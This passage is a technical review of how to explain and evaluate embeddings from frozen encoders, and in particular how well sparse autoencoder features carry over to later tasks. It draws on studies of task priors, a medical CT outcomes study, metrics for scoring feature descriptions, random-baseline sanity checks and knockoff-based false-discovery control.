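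*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* looks at how the dimensions vary together across 12.1 million samples from the continental United States. It measures effective dimensionality by the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Two components with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or 1.2. For AlphaEarth the ratio was 13.3 out of a possible 64. Within small neighbourhoods of similar places it averaged 10.0. Few pairs of dimensions were strongly correlated, only 47 out of 2,016 above 0.5, so the concentration comes from many weaker correlations. Rotating the embedding wouldn't change the participation ratio, which therefore provides no evidence about whether the axes are special.

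The paper warns against reading its labels too literally. It calls A59 a temperature dimension but adds that A59 alone doesn't encode temperature, because the signal is spread over groups of dimensions. These groups also differ by region, with temperature dimensions dominant on the Great Plains and vegetation dimensions dominant in the Pacific Northwest.

Even directions may change meaning from place to place. Linear probes trained on the whole country predicted elevation with an R² of 0.98 and precipitation with 0.84. The researchers also trained separate probes on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 places. The local precipitation directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the national one, barely above the 0.10 expected for random directions. For elevation, the average was 0.36. Some of this is probably noise, since each local probe fits 64 weights to 100 examples. The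 relationship between rainfall and the landscape also varies by region, as the researchers acknowledge. A national direction can therefore predict precipitation accurately across the country but explain little about why two neighbouring valleys have different embeddings.

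## Does one explanation cover tasks that come later?

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. An explanation that covers the first dimension and leaves out the second accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. A head with weights (1, 0) loses nothing by this, and a head with weights (0, 1) loses everything. For any linear head, the share of the score's variance that goes unexplained is

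w₂² / (9w₁² + w₂²),

which is 10 per cent for the weights (1, 1) and 50 per cent for (1, 3).

The stored table of attributions avoids this problem because it has a column for every dimension. But few people will read 3,072 columns, so most explanations are shorter, such as a list of the 32 sparse features active in a text. Whoever shortens an explanation also decides, often without noticing, which later tasks it will serve, and the 90 per cent figure does not reflect that decision.

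### Measuring the damage task by task

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, replaces the single figure with a separate one for each task. Let X be a table of embeddings with n rows, one per example, and let y be a list of n targets, such as 1 for each customer who later left and 0 for each who stayed. Ridge regression fits a linear head by finding the weights w that minimise

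(1/n)·‖Xw − y‖² + λ·‖w‖²,

where λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for large weights. The head's predictions for the n examples are then

ŷ = K_X·y, with K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix K_X is the ridge-prediction operator. It depends on the embeddings and λ but not on the targets, so it gives the predictions for every possible y.

If a sparse autoencoder turns X into the reconstruction X̂, the distortion of the task y is

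D(y) = ‖K_X·y − K_X̂·y‖².

This compares a head trained on the original embeddings with a new head trained on the reconstructions. In the two-dimensional example with λ = 1, the original head reproduces 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 of a target that follows the first dimension and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 of one that follows the second. If the reconstructions omit the second dimension, the new head still reproduces 0.9 of the first target but none of the second. For targets of length one, the distortion is therefore 0 for the first and 0.5² = 0.25 for the second.

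Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features but distort different tasks. For example, suppose two messages have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 0.5. Each reconstruction below stretches one embedding by half and uses one active feature per message.

| Reconstructed embeddings | Squared error | Distortion of the targets (1, 0) | Distortion of the targets (0, 1) |
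|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.037 |

Which reconstruction is better depends on the task. D(y) measures how much the predictions change, whether they get better or worse. In this example, with targets (1, 0), the original head predicts 0.5 for the first message, and the head trained on the first reconstruction predicts 0.69, which is closer to the target of 1. D(y) also compares predictions on the same examples used to train the heads, so a low value doesn't guarantee similar predictions for new messages.

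### Equal weighting is a task prior too

To judge a reconstruction by one number again, an analyst has to average the distortion over tasks, and the average needs a task prior. In Deshpande's theory, the prior enters through the matrix Σ = E[y·yᵀ], whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the targets for examples i and j. The average distortion is

E[D(y)] = tr(Σ·(K_X − K_X̂)²),

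where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The neutral choice, Σ = I, weights all directions of y equally, but it also makes the targets of different examples uncorrelated. Two almost identical complaints are then no more likely to get similar labels than a complaint and a thank-you note, which is untrue of nearly all tasks that a company would pay for.

There is also more than one way to weight tasks equally. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) builds representations for unknown tasks from a network's intermediate layers, and it applies equal weighting to the head's weights instead of the targets:

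E[w] = 0 and E[w·wᵀ] = (R²/d)·I,

where d is the number of dimensions and R sets the typical size of the weights. The paper calls this a "Spherical Task Prior" and states it openly as an assumption. If we apply it to an existing linear head that receives the reconstruction ĥ instead of the embedding h, the average squared error in the head's score is

E[(w·(h − ĥ))²] = (R²/d)·‖h − ĥ‖².

This is the ordinary reconstruction error times a constant. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct embeddings is therefore optimised for a population of later heads whose weights point in every direction equally often.

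The two versions of equal weighting assign different importance to the second dimension. With equal weighting of the heads' weights, the loss from omitting a dimension with variance v is v, up to a constant. With equal weighting of the targets, the loss is (v/(v + λ))². If the analyst counts tasks about the omitted dimension ω times as much, the second loss becomes ω·(v/(v + λ))².

| Task prior | Cost of omitting the first dimension | Cost of omitting the second dimension |
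|---|---|---|
| All head weights equal | 9 | 1 |
| All targets equal, λ = 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| All targets equal, λ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Second dimension counts five times as much, λ = 1 | 0.81 | 1.25 |

With a small penalty λ, a head can use a low-variance dimension almost as well as a high-variance one, so the losses from dropping them are nearly equal. Dropping the high-variance dimension is still always worse, because the loss rises with the variance. Deshpande proves this for a simplified problem that lets the explanation keep a fixed number of directions and ignores sparsity. Only an unequal prior can make the second dimension more worth keeping than the first. Here, tasks about the second dimension would have to count more than 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 times as much as tasks about the first.

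Judging representations by the predictions they allow is an older idea, which *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) used to compare encoders. *GULP* defines the distance between two encoders as the largest difference between their ridge predictions over all targets of limited size. However, its formula adds up the squared differences over a full set of unrelated tasks, which gives an upper limit on the largest squared difference. For example, if the predictions differ by 0.5 on each of two such tasks and on no others, the largest squared difference is 0.25 but the formula gives 0.5.

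In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) interpret the same formula as an average over tasks with Σ = I. They show that several other popular measures of similarity between networks, including centred kernel alignment, are also averages with this equal weighting and differ mainly in how they penalise the heads' weights. Researchers who use these measures therefore implicitly adopt a task prior.

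A more realistic prior would give similar inputs similar labels. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, construct one from a reference encoder. If s is the similarity between two inputs according to that encoder, the inputs share a label with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s/T)).

The temperature T controls how closely the tasks follow the reference encoder. At T = 0.5, the probability is 0.88 for a similarity of 1, 0.50 for a similarity of 0 and 0.12 for a similarity of −1. At very high temperatures, it is close to 0.5 for every pair. Patel and Balestriero use this prior to calculate the mean and variance of a model's performance across tasks without training any heads.

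But a task that depends on something the reference encoder ignores counts as improbable, even if it is the task a customer has. In the comparison of image models, the reference was an EfficientNet, and EfficientNets ranked highest, ahead of more recent vision transformers. The choice of reference may have biased the ranking towards similar models.

### An autoencoder trained to preserve predictions

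Deshpande also used the distortion to train sparse autoencoders. The loss is

L = α·‖X − X̂‖²/‖X‖² + γ·‖(K_X − K_X̂)·Y‖²/‖K_X·Y‖² + L_sparse,

where each column of Y is a target list drawn according to the task prior, L_sparse covers any sparsity penalty, and α and γ set the weights of the other two terms.

The first term is ordinary reconstruction error. Without it, the autoencoder could return a rotated copy of the embeddings, because rotation leaves K_X unchanged. The weights of an existing head would then no longer fit the returned embeddings.

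In the first experiment, Deshpande generated artificial data from overlapping sparse features and specified in advance that tasks based on a group of weak features mattered more. The test tasks were new combinations of the same features. Median distortion on them fell from 0.176 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.133. Deshpande reports a reduction of 25.3 per cent, which is presumably the median reduction over ten pairs of runs, since the two medians give 24.1 per cent. Distortion fell in all ten pairs, and reconstruction did not get worse.

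One control makes this less impressive. It used the same kind of prior but shuffled the targets among the examples, so they no longer matched the data. The correct prior had only 14.1 per cent less distortion than this control, which implies that roughly half of the improvement didn't depend on declaring the right tasks. The experiment also can't show what happens to a task outside the declared group.

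The second experiment used the language model GPT-2 small and weighted all targets equally. Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders, each with one ordinary autoencoder and one that used the new loss, on the 768 numbers that the model computes for each token after its eighth block. These numbers are a language model's internal activations, not a text encoder's embeddings. On new text, the autoencoders with the new loss had 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less distortion on average than the ordinary ones, and very slightly lower reconstruction error. A larger γ reduced distortion by about 24 per cent but raised reconstruction error by about 7 per cent.

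The new loss does better on average but worse on some tasks. Deshpande drew thousands of random target lists for groups of 128 tokens and counted a difference only if it exceeded 5 per cent of the ordinary autoencoder's average distortion for the group. The new loss did better on 67.0 to 69.4 per cent of the targets and worse on 8.7 to 10.0 per cent, and the rest showed no clear difference. An analyst couldn't identify in advance which targets would do worse, because random labels for 128 tokens don't correspond to any named task, and the targets that benefited varied almost at random from one pair of autoencoders to the next.

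All of these figures are for new heads trained on the reconstructions. To test existing weights, Deshpande fed the reconstructions back into the rest of GPT-2. On web text, the new loss kept the model's output slightly closer to the original than the ordinary autoencoder did. On a name-tracking test, where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower with the new loss.

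The features didn't become more useful to a reader either. Deshpande tested one pair of autoencoders for another language model, Pythia-160M, by fitting probes to their features for 113 labelled tasks. The average area under the curve was 0.004 lower for the new loss when the probes used five features, and almost the same when they used all of them.

The test with existing weights is more relevant to the company with the frozen text encoder, because its later heads will normally run on the original embeddings and the dictionary is only needed to explain their scores. The error that matters is then w·(h − ĥ), where w is the head's actual weights. The new loss doesn't target this error. The loss would help more if the company wanted to store the sparse codes instead of the embeddings and train its heads on the reconstructions.

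### Glyph: one dictionary for 141 diseases

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests reuse on a much larger scale, with finished embeddings and real outcomes from patients who had an abdominal CT scan. One frozen encoder turned each scan into 2,048 numbers, another turned the radiologist's written findings into 4,096, and a third turned the patient's recent laboratory results into 768.

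Holland and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per encoder, without using diagnoses, on 15,331 scans from 11,009 patients at Stanford's main hospital. Each autoencoder had 8,192 dictionary entries, with 40 active at a time. They used a nested version, in which the first 128 entries must give a rough reconstruction on their own, so that the dictionary includes both broad and narrow concepts. This produced 3,315 working features for the reports, 627 for the laboratory results and 343 for the scans. The scan count is far lower than the 2,048 dimensions of the scan embedding.

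The tasks came afterwards. For each of the 4,285 features and 141 diseases, Holland and colleagues fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·c,

where p is the probability of a first diagnosis between one and four years after the scan, c is the feature's strength in standard deviations, and a and b are fitted numbers. The odds ratio exp(b) is the factor by which the odds of the disease rise when the feature is one standard deviation stronger. Out of 604,185 pairs, 4,463 had an odds ratio above 1 that passed a very strict significance test. They involved 397 features.

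They then applied the same encoders and autoencoders, without retraining, to patients who had played no part in this search.

| New patients | Number of patients | Associations tested | Associations replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic, without laboratory results | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The community hospital probably has the highest rate because it has the most patients, which makes real associations easier to detect.

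One report feature, named "liver cirrhosis and varices", was associated with 39 of the 141 diseases, so the same description could be reused for each of them. The feature's odds ratio for later liver cancer was 2.45 in the original patients and 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64 in the three new groups.

An association doesn't establish that a feature matters for a disease in its own right. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for up to ten other features and for patient characteristics such as age, sex and smoking, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations remained. A feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, probably because fluid accumulates in many serious illnesses. The feature's name was still correct for all 68 diseases, but for most of them the feature reflected how ill the patient was in general.

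### What the sparse features lost

Holland and colleagues also trained predictors on the original embeddings and on the sparse features. The table shows the average area under the curve over the 141 diseases, where 0.5 is chance.

| Data | Embedding, same hospital | Sparse features, same hospital | Embedding, community hospital | Sparse features, community hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
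| Laboratory results | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Written reports | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The scan features lost almost nothing. The score for the report features fell from 0.72 to 0.63, losing about 40 per cent of the embedding's advantage over chance, even though the chosen autoencoders reconstructed more than 90 per cent of the variance for all three kinds of data. This seems to be a large-scale version of the two-dimensional example, with the information about future disease concentrated in the part of the embedding that varies least. Another possible cause is that the predictors used the sparse codes rather than the reconstructions, and may have overfitted because there were thousands of features and few cases of each disease. The paper's introduction goes too far in saying that the features preserve the encoders' predictive capacity, since the report features clearly didn't.

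The scan encoder's training explains the good result for scans more simply than the quality of the dictionary does. The encoder, Merlin, was trained partly on diagnosis codes, so predicting diagnoses was not an unforeseen task for it. The report encoder, by contrast, is a general text model.

The usefulness of the sparse features also varied by disease. For each of 21 outcomes, Holland and colleagues built a predictor from risk markers in the medical literature, then added ten sparse features chosen for that outcome. The average area under the curve on new patients rose from 0.749 to 0.774. It rose from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis and from 0.824 to 0.854 for one type of heart failure, but barely changed for dementia (0.871 to 0.870) and Alzheimer's disease (0.840 to 0.842). The comparison was with published markers, so it doesn't measure how much the full embeddings would have added.

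Some concepts had no feature of their own. No single laboratory feature isolated protein loss in the urine, one of the two main measures of chronic kidney disease. Very high values were spread across several features that mostly reflected low albumin in the blood. A doctor whose later task depended on urinary protein would not find it in the list of feature names, although the embedding may well contain the information.

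The study depends on downstream tasks more than its design suggests. Holland and colleagues ranked 1,278 possible outcomes by how well the embeddings predicted them and chose 141 from the top 150. This excluded outcomes that the embeddings predicted badly, so the results don't show the success rate for an arbitrary later disease. The researchers also named only the 397 features with at least one association, so the tasks determined which features were explained. For a disease outside the list, the embedding might contain a relevant feature that was never named.

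The scan features preserved predictions best but were the hardest to name. Holland and colleagues tested each name by giving it to a language model along with 40 patients, half of whom strongly activated the feature. The model had to tell the two halves apart with an accuracy of 75 per cent. At the original hospital, 88.6 per cent of the report features passed but only 52.5 per cent of the scan features, whose names had to come from the written reports. The scan feature associated with the most diseases, 96 of 141, is still listed as an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern".

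### Linear heads, curved heads and new data

Reuse is best supported for linear heads, because their scores split exactly. With sparse features, though, no one can guarantee in advance that the error term will be small for a new head. Deshpande's experiments suggest that training can lower the average damage for newly fitted linear heads without worsening reconstruction, but they covered only a language model's activations, and some tasks did worse. Holland and colleagues worked in a setting closer to the company's, with finished embeddings and real outcomes. However, they trained new predictors on the features and discarded the autoencoders' decoders, which are needed to break down the score of a head that runs on the original embedding.

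For curved heads, a limit on the error follows from the head's steepness. If the output never changes by more than L when the embedding moves by a distance of one, then

|D(h) − D(ĥ)| ≤ L·‖h − ĥ‖,

where D is now the head's output. In the earlier example, two sparse features reconstructed the embedding of "late refund" with a squared error of 0.16, so the distance is 0.4. The fraud head max(0, h₃ − 1) has an L of 1, and its output can change by at most 0.4. This holds for any task, but L is unknown until the head arrives, and the limit covers only the output, not how much each feature contributed to it.

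Few experiments test nonlinear heads. The best evidence that one explanation can cover later tasks comes from TAGE's results on twelve tasks with hidden-layer heads, but its explainer received each head's gradient before scoring anything. Deshpande leaves nonlinear heads to future work. In preliminary experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced ridge regression with logistic regression and found that GULP no longer predicted how differently two encoders would perform. A logistic head still computes a linear score, so the change is small, yet an analyst apparently can't rely on ridge regression to predict which heads will perform worse.

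Changes in the data can make a stored explanation wrong even if the head stays the same. The scan features transferred well between hospitals. For the written reports, reconstruction got steadily worse with distance from the original hospital, and predictions were worse at the Mayo Clinic. The names transferred better than the associations. For report features, 76.6 per cent of the names passed the test at the community hospital and 86.7 per cent passed at the Mayo Clinic.

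An association can fail to replicate even when the feature keeps its meaning. A report feature for metastatic cancer had 32 associations, of which 25 replicated in new patients at the original hospital, 26 at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues suspect that the Mayo Clinic records diagnoses differently, which would mean that the task changed rather than the meaning of the feature.

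All of these patients had abdominal scans at American hospitals, so the shift was moderate. The shift was larger for the language-model feature for "living room" that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, which did much worse in French than in English. If the company's customers start writing in another language, the company will have to test its feature names again, even though the encoder and dictionary haven't changed.

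## How to check an explanation when the tasks are unknown

Once a task head exists, an analyst can test an explanation against the head's decisions, as in the fidelity scores for TAGE. Without a head, the right test depends on what the explanation claims. For example, masking the word "charged" can show whether it affected an embedding, but not whether "refused refunds" is an accurate label for a sparse feature.

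| Claim | Check | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| These input parts shape the embedding | Mask them and measure how far the embedding moves | Masking random parts |
| This dimension or sparse feature stands for something | Predict from the description where it will be active | Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow |
| Training produced this structure | Repeat the analysis with random components and new starting points | An untrained encoder or a random dictionary |
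| The explanation will serve later tasks | Try it on tasks that its makers have not seen | The worst task as well as the average |

### Masking the parts that should matter

Crabbé and van der Schaar's masking test works for any ranking of input parts. The analyst masks the top few parts and measures how far the embedding moves. The ranking passes if that distance is larger than the average distance after masking the same number of parts at random. In the toy example, "late refund" has the embedding (2, −1, 0.5). Masking "late" changes it to (0.5, 0, 0.5), a distance of 1.80, and masking "refund" changes it to (1.5, −1, 0), a distance of 0.71. Masking one of the two words at random moves the embedding by 1.25 on average, so a ranking that puts "late" first passes and one that puts "refund" first fails.

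Passing this test shows that the embedding depends more on these parts than on most others. It doesn't show what the embedding represents, or whether a later head will use the dimensions that changed. Label-free importance passed easily, and RELAX and COCOA did well in related tests, but that success can be partly circular.

Suppose three words contribute (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the embedding (4, 0). Removing the first word moves the embedding by 2 but leaves its direction unchanged, so its cosine similarity to the original stays at 1. Removing either of the other words moves it by only 1.41 but lowers the similarity to 0.95. An explanation based on cosine similarity therefore ranks the first word last. If the analyst also grades the explanation by cosine similarity, this ranking looks perfect, even though it is the worst possible by distance. Grading by distance doesn't give an independent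 check if the encoder outputs vectors of length one, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity and both measures give the same ranking.

Lin and colleagues evaluated COCOA first with the same similarity, corpus and foil that had produced the explanations, and then with a classifier. In the first evaluation, COCOA did best with every attribution method, encoder and dataset. In the second, it did not do best in every comparison. The first evaluation is circular, but it is still useful for comparing attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and random masking, when both explain the same number. Showing that the number was worth explaining requires a measure that played no part in making the explanation, such as the score of a head that the analyst has held out.

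Masking can also mislead, because a message with three words missing or an X-ray with a grey square on it may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data. The embedding may then change because the input is unusual, not because the missing part mattered. The blurring that Lin and colleagues used leaves an image closer to a real photograph than a black patch does, but the image is still artificial.

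Masking can make an input look strange, and comparing against random masks corrects for this only if they make it look equally strange. Top-ranked pixels often form a connected patch, while randomly chosen pixels are scattered, so the random masks should match the real ones in shape as well as size. In a text, the analyst can replace a word instead of deleting it, turning "I was charged twice" into "I was called twice", and average over several replacements so that no single one determines the result. The analyst can also measure how far each masked input's embedding is from the nearest embedding of a real input. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between embeddings of real inputs, there is little reason to trust the result.

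### Predicting activity from a description

The Predictor that O'Neill and colleagues used is one case of a general test in which a person or a language model uses a feature's description to predict which inputs will activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 earlier evaluation methods into this scheme. Each method compares the feature's activity on every input with a judgement of whether the description applies to that input. The test inputs must not include any that were used to write the description.

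Let A be the number of inputs on which the feature is active, P the number on which the description predicts activity, and B the number on which both hold. A common score is

F1 = 2B / (A + P).

It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if none of them is right. For a dimension, whose values vary by degree, correlation is more suitable:

r = average of (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / (σ_a·σ_p),

where aᵢ is the value on input i, pᵢ is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, and σ_a and σ_p are their standard deviations.

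Suppose a sparse feature is active on 20 of 10,000 new messages, and these 20 are the only ones about refused refunds. The table shows scores for four descriptions of the feature. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on these 20 messages and the accuracy on the other 9,980.

| Description | Messages predicted active | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
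| "Refused refunds" | 20, all correct | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Refunds" | 200, including the 20 | 98.2% | 99.1% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| "Refused refunds for flights" | 10, all correct | 99.9% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| "Never active" | 0 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 0 | – |

A description that never predicts activity has higher accuracy than "refunds", even though "refunds" finds all 20 active messages. Balanced accuracy gives the empty description a low score, but it still gives the overly broad "refunds" 99.1 per cent. Nine out of ten messages that "refunds" flags are inactive, but these 180 false alarms are a small share of the 9,980 inactive messages. F1 and correlation are much lower for "refunds" because they measure the false alarms relative to the 20 active messages.

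Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive inputs are common, but they have the same weakness as balanced accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues used three abstracts of each kind, and Holland and colleagues used 20 patients of each kind. With 50 active messages and 50 random inactive ones, the inactive ones have a 40 per cent chance of including no false alarm for the explanation "refunds", which would then get a perfect score on any measure. The remedy is to test many more inactive messages, weight both groups by their real frequencies, and add near misses, such as messages about refunds that the company approved.

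Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for the measures themselves. They took the correct labels for a unit of a network and either deleted half of them at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, or added the same number of random ones, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score both times, and to pass it had to do so for more than 90 per cent of units, in vision and language models as well as in simulations.

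Only five of 18 measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is B / (A + P − B). Balanced accuracy fell for 99 per cent of real units when labels were missing, but for only 54 per cent when there were extra labels. Correlation fell for over 99 per cent of units in both cases, but with extra labels the share dropped to 60 per cent when half the test inputs were among those that activated the unit most strongly. The failures came mainly from units that are rarely active. In a simulation with units active on more than a tenth of inputs, nearly every measure could detect the extra labels.

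The scores also vary when nothing about the feature has changed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same automated test five times on one sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two autoencoders tested once each must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Each of these scores is an average over many features, so the score of a single feature is bound to vary more.

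A good score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, which can happen even if the encoder has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, and the features got description scores similar to those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network processes the same word similarly each time, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

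### Comparing learned features with random ones

Heap and colleagues randomised the model and trained the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from February 2026, did the reverse. They used trained language models and kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values, either the encoder that detects features or the decoder that holds their directions. This gave three baselines:

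- Frozen Decoder, in which every direction stays random
- Soft-Frozen Decoder, in which each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point
- Frozen Encoder, in which the weights that detect each feature stay random, and only the threshold and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. In the table, the probe uses the single best feature for each concept. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one of the model's answers without changing others, such as making it answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

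| Autoencoder | Variance retained | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Guessing would score 0.5, because half of the test passages activated the feature. In the Frozen Encoder, about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7, so an analyst who shows only the features with the best descriptions could fill a page with random ones.

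The paper's summary states that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but it uses the best baseline for each measure. The probe result comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing result from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and neither baseline comes that close on both measures. Across three layers in two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probes and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal.

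The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept it has learned, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations rarely reach even 0.1. Both decoder baselines also train the part that determines when a feature is active, which is what a description is about. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter control for feature names, and most of its features scored 0.7 or less. The test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, which hardly penalises broad names and may have hidden further differences.

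Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the study holds up as a critique. It tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the designs retained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

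Later work addresses the study only indirectly. Chanin cites it and presents the audit as complementary. On artificial data, two popular measures did badly, and one ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Probes with a few features tracked true quality best, but they hit a ceiling. Their accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check description scores this way because artificial features have no meaning in words.

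Two other studies compared trained dictionaries with random baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained autoencoder's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. A rule set in advance required the trained version to be clearly better on at least 12 of 16 matching tasks, and it was better in 16 of 17 comparisons. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), all 15 trained dictionaries were better than a random direction at changing the model's behaviour, but 13 were worse than a direction found by subtracting one average from another. Dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point were up to 18.4 percentage points apart. Beating a random baseline is therefore an easy test to pass, and a result from a single training run may be due to chance.

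A more demanding test is to check whether the same features return in a new training run. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 can get high description scores but don't recur from one run to the next. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal a problem that description scores miss. Recurrence also takes more training than good reconstruction. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that reconstruction in a small transformer stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, while the similarity between dictionaries from different runs kept rising for more than 1,000. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every such similarity next to the value for random dictionaries, which is sensible because large dictionaries contain some similar directions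 by chance.

These results come mostly from language models' internal activations, not from finished embeddings. The best evidence for text encoders is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), for which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, while the figure for principal components, the directions of greatest variance, was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

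Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory that embeddings are sums of a few "atomic" features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Random directions would almost never match this closely in 3,072 dimensions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions probably wouldn't either. If two of its dictionaries learned the same concept from different random starting points, their directions for it would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

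The comparison with principal components doesn't separate what the encoder learned from patterns already present in the texts, because principal components are not an untrained encoder. A match also doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single meaning. One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary mostly separated these meanings. The evidence is less encouraging for satellite embeddings, because Benson and colleagues found that an untrained dictionary's features were about as specific as trained ones.

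### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

An analyst who compares 4,000 sparse features with one property, and accepts every association that is significant at the 5 per cent level, will find about 200 even if none is real. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical remedy for this problem, called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but that a program generates without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives the features and their knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

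Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on feature j and β̃ⱼ is its weight on the knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be −0.2 as 0.2. The number of very negative scores therefore estimates how many of the very positive ones are accidents. The method keeps every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

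(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Here q is the share of false discoveries that the analyst will accept. Enkhbayar set it to 0.1 and tested 512 very active features of the small language model Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method kept 129 features, with a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because 12 would have made the ratio 13/129, just over 0.1.

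The guarantee limits the average share of false features over many repetitions to 10 per cent. A single selection can exceed that, so the guarantee does not support the paper's conclusion that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false. It also requires knockoffs that accurately imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but sparse features are often exactly zero, so the classifier may be able to tell knockoffs from originals for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

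The paper also calls the other 75 per cent noise or spurious correlation, which doesn't follow. A relevant feature can miss the threshold because the data are limited or because another feature carries the same information. Strongly negative scores aren't a sign of "misleading" features either, since some should occur by chance under the method's assumptions.

Knockoffs need labels, so they can't certify a task-free dictionary as a whole. With sentiment labels on film reviews, a feature counts as "real" only if it is associated with sentiment, so a feature for delivery times would rightly fail. Knockoffs are more useful for a narrower claim, such as that certain features reveal whether a message is urgent. The company can label a few thousand messages and use knockoffs to limit how many features it lists by accident.

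### Hidden tasks and random heads

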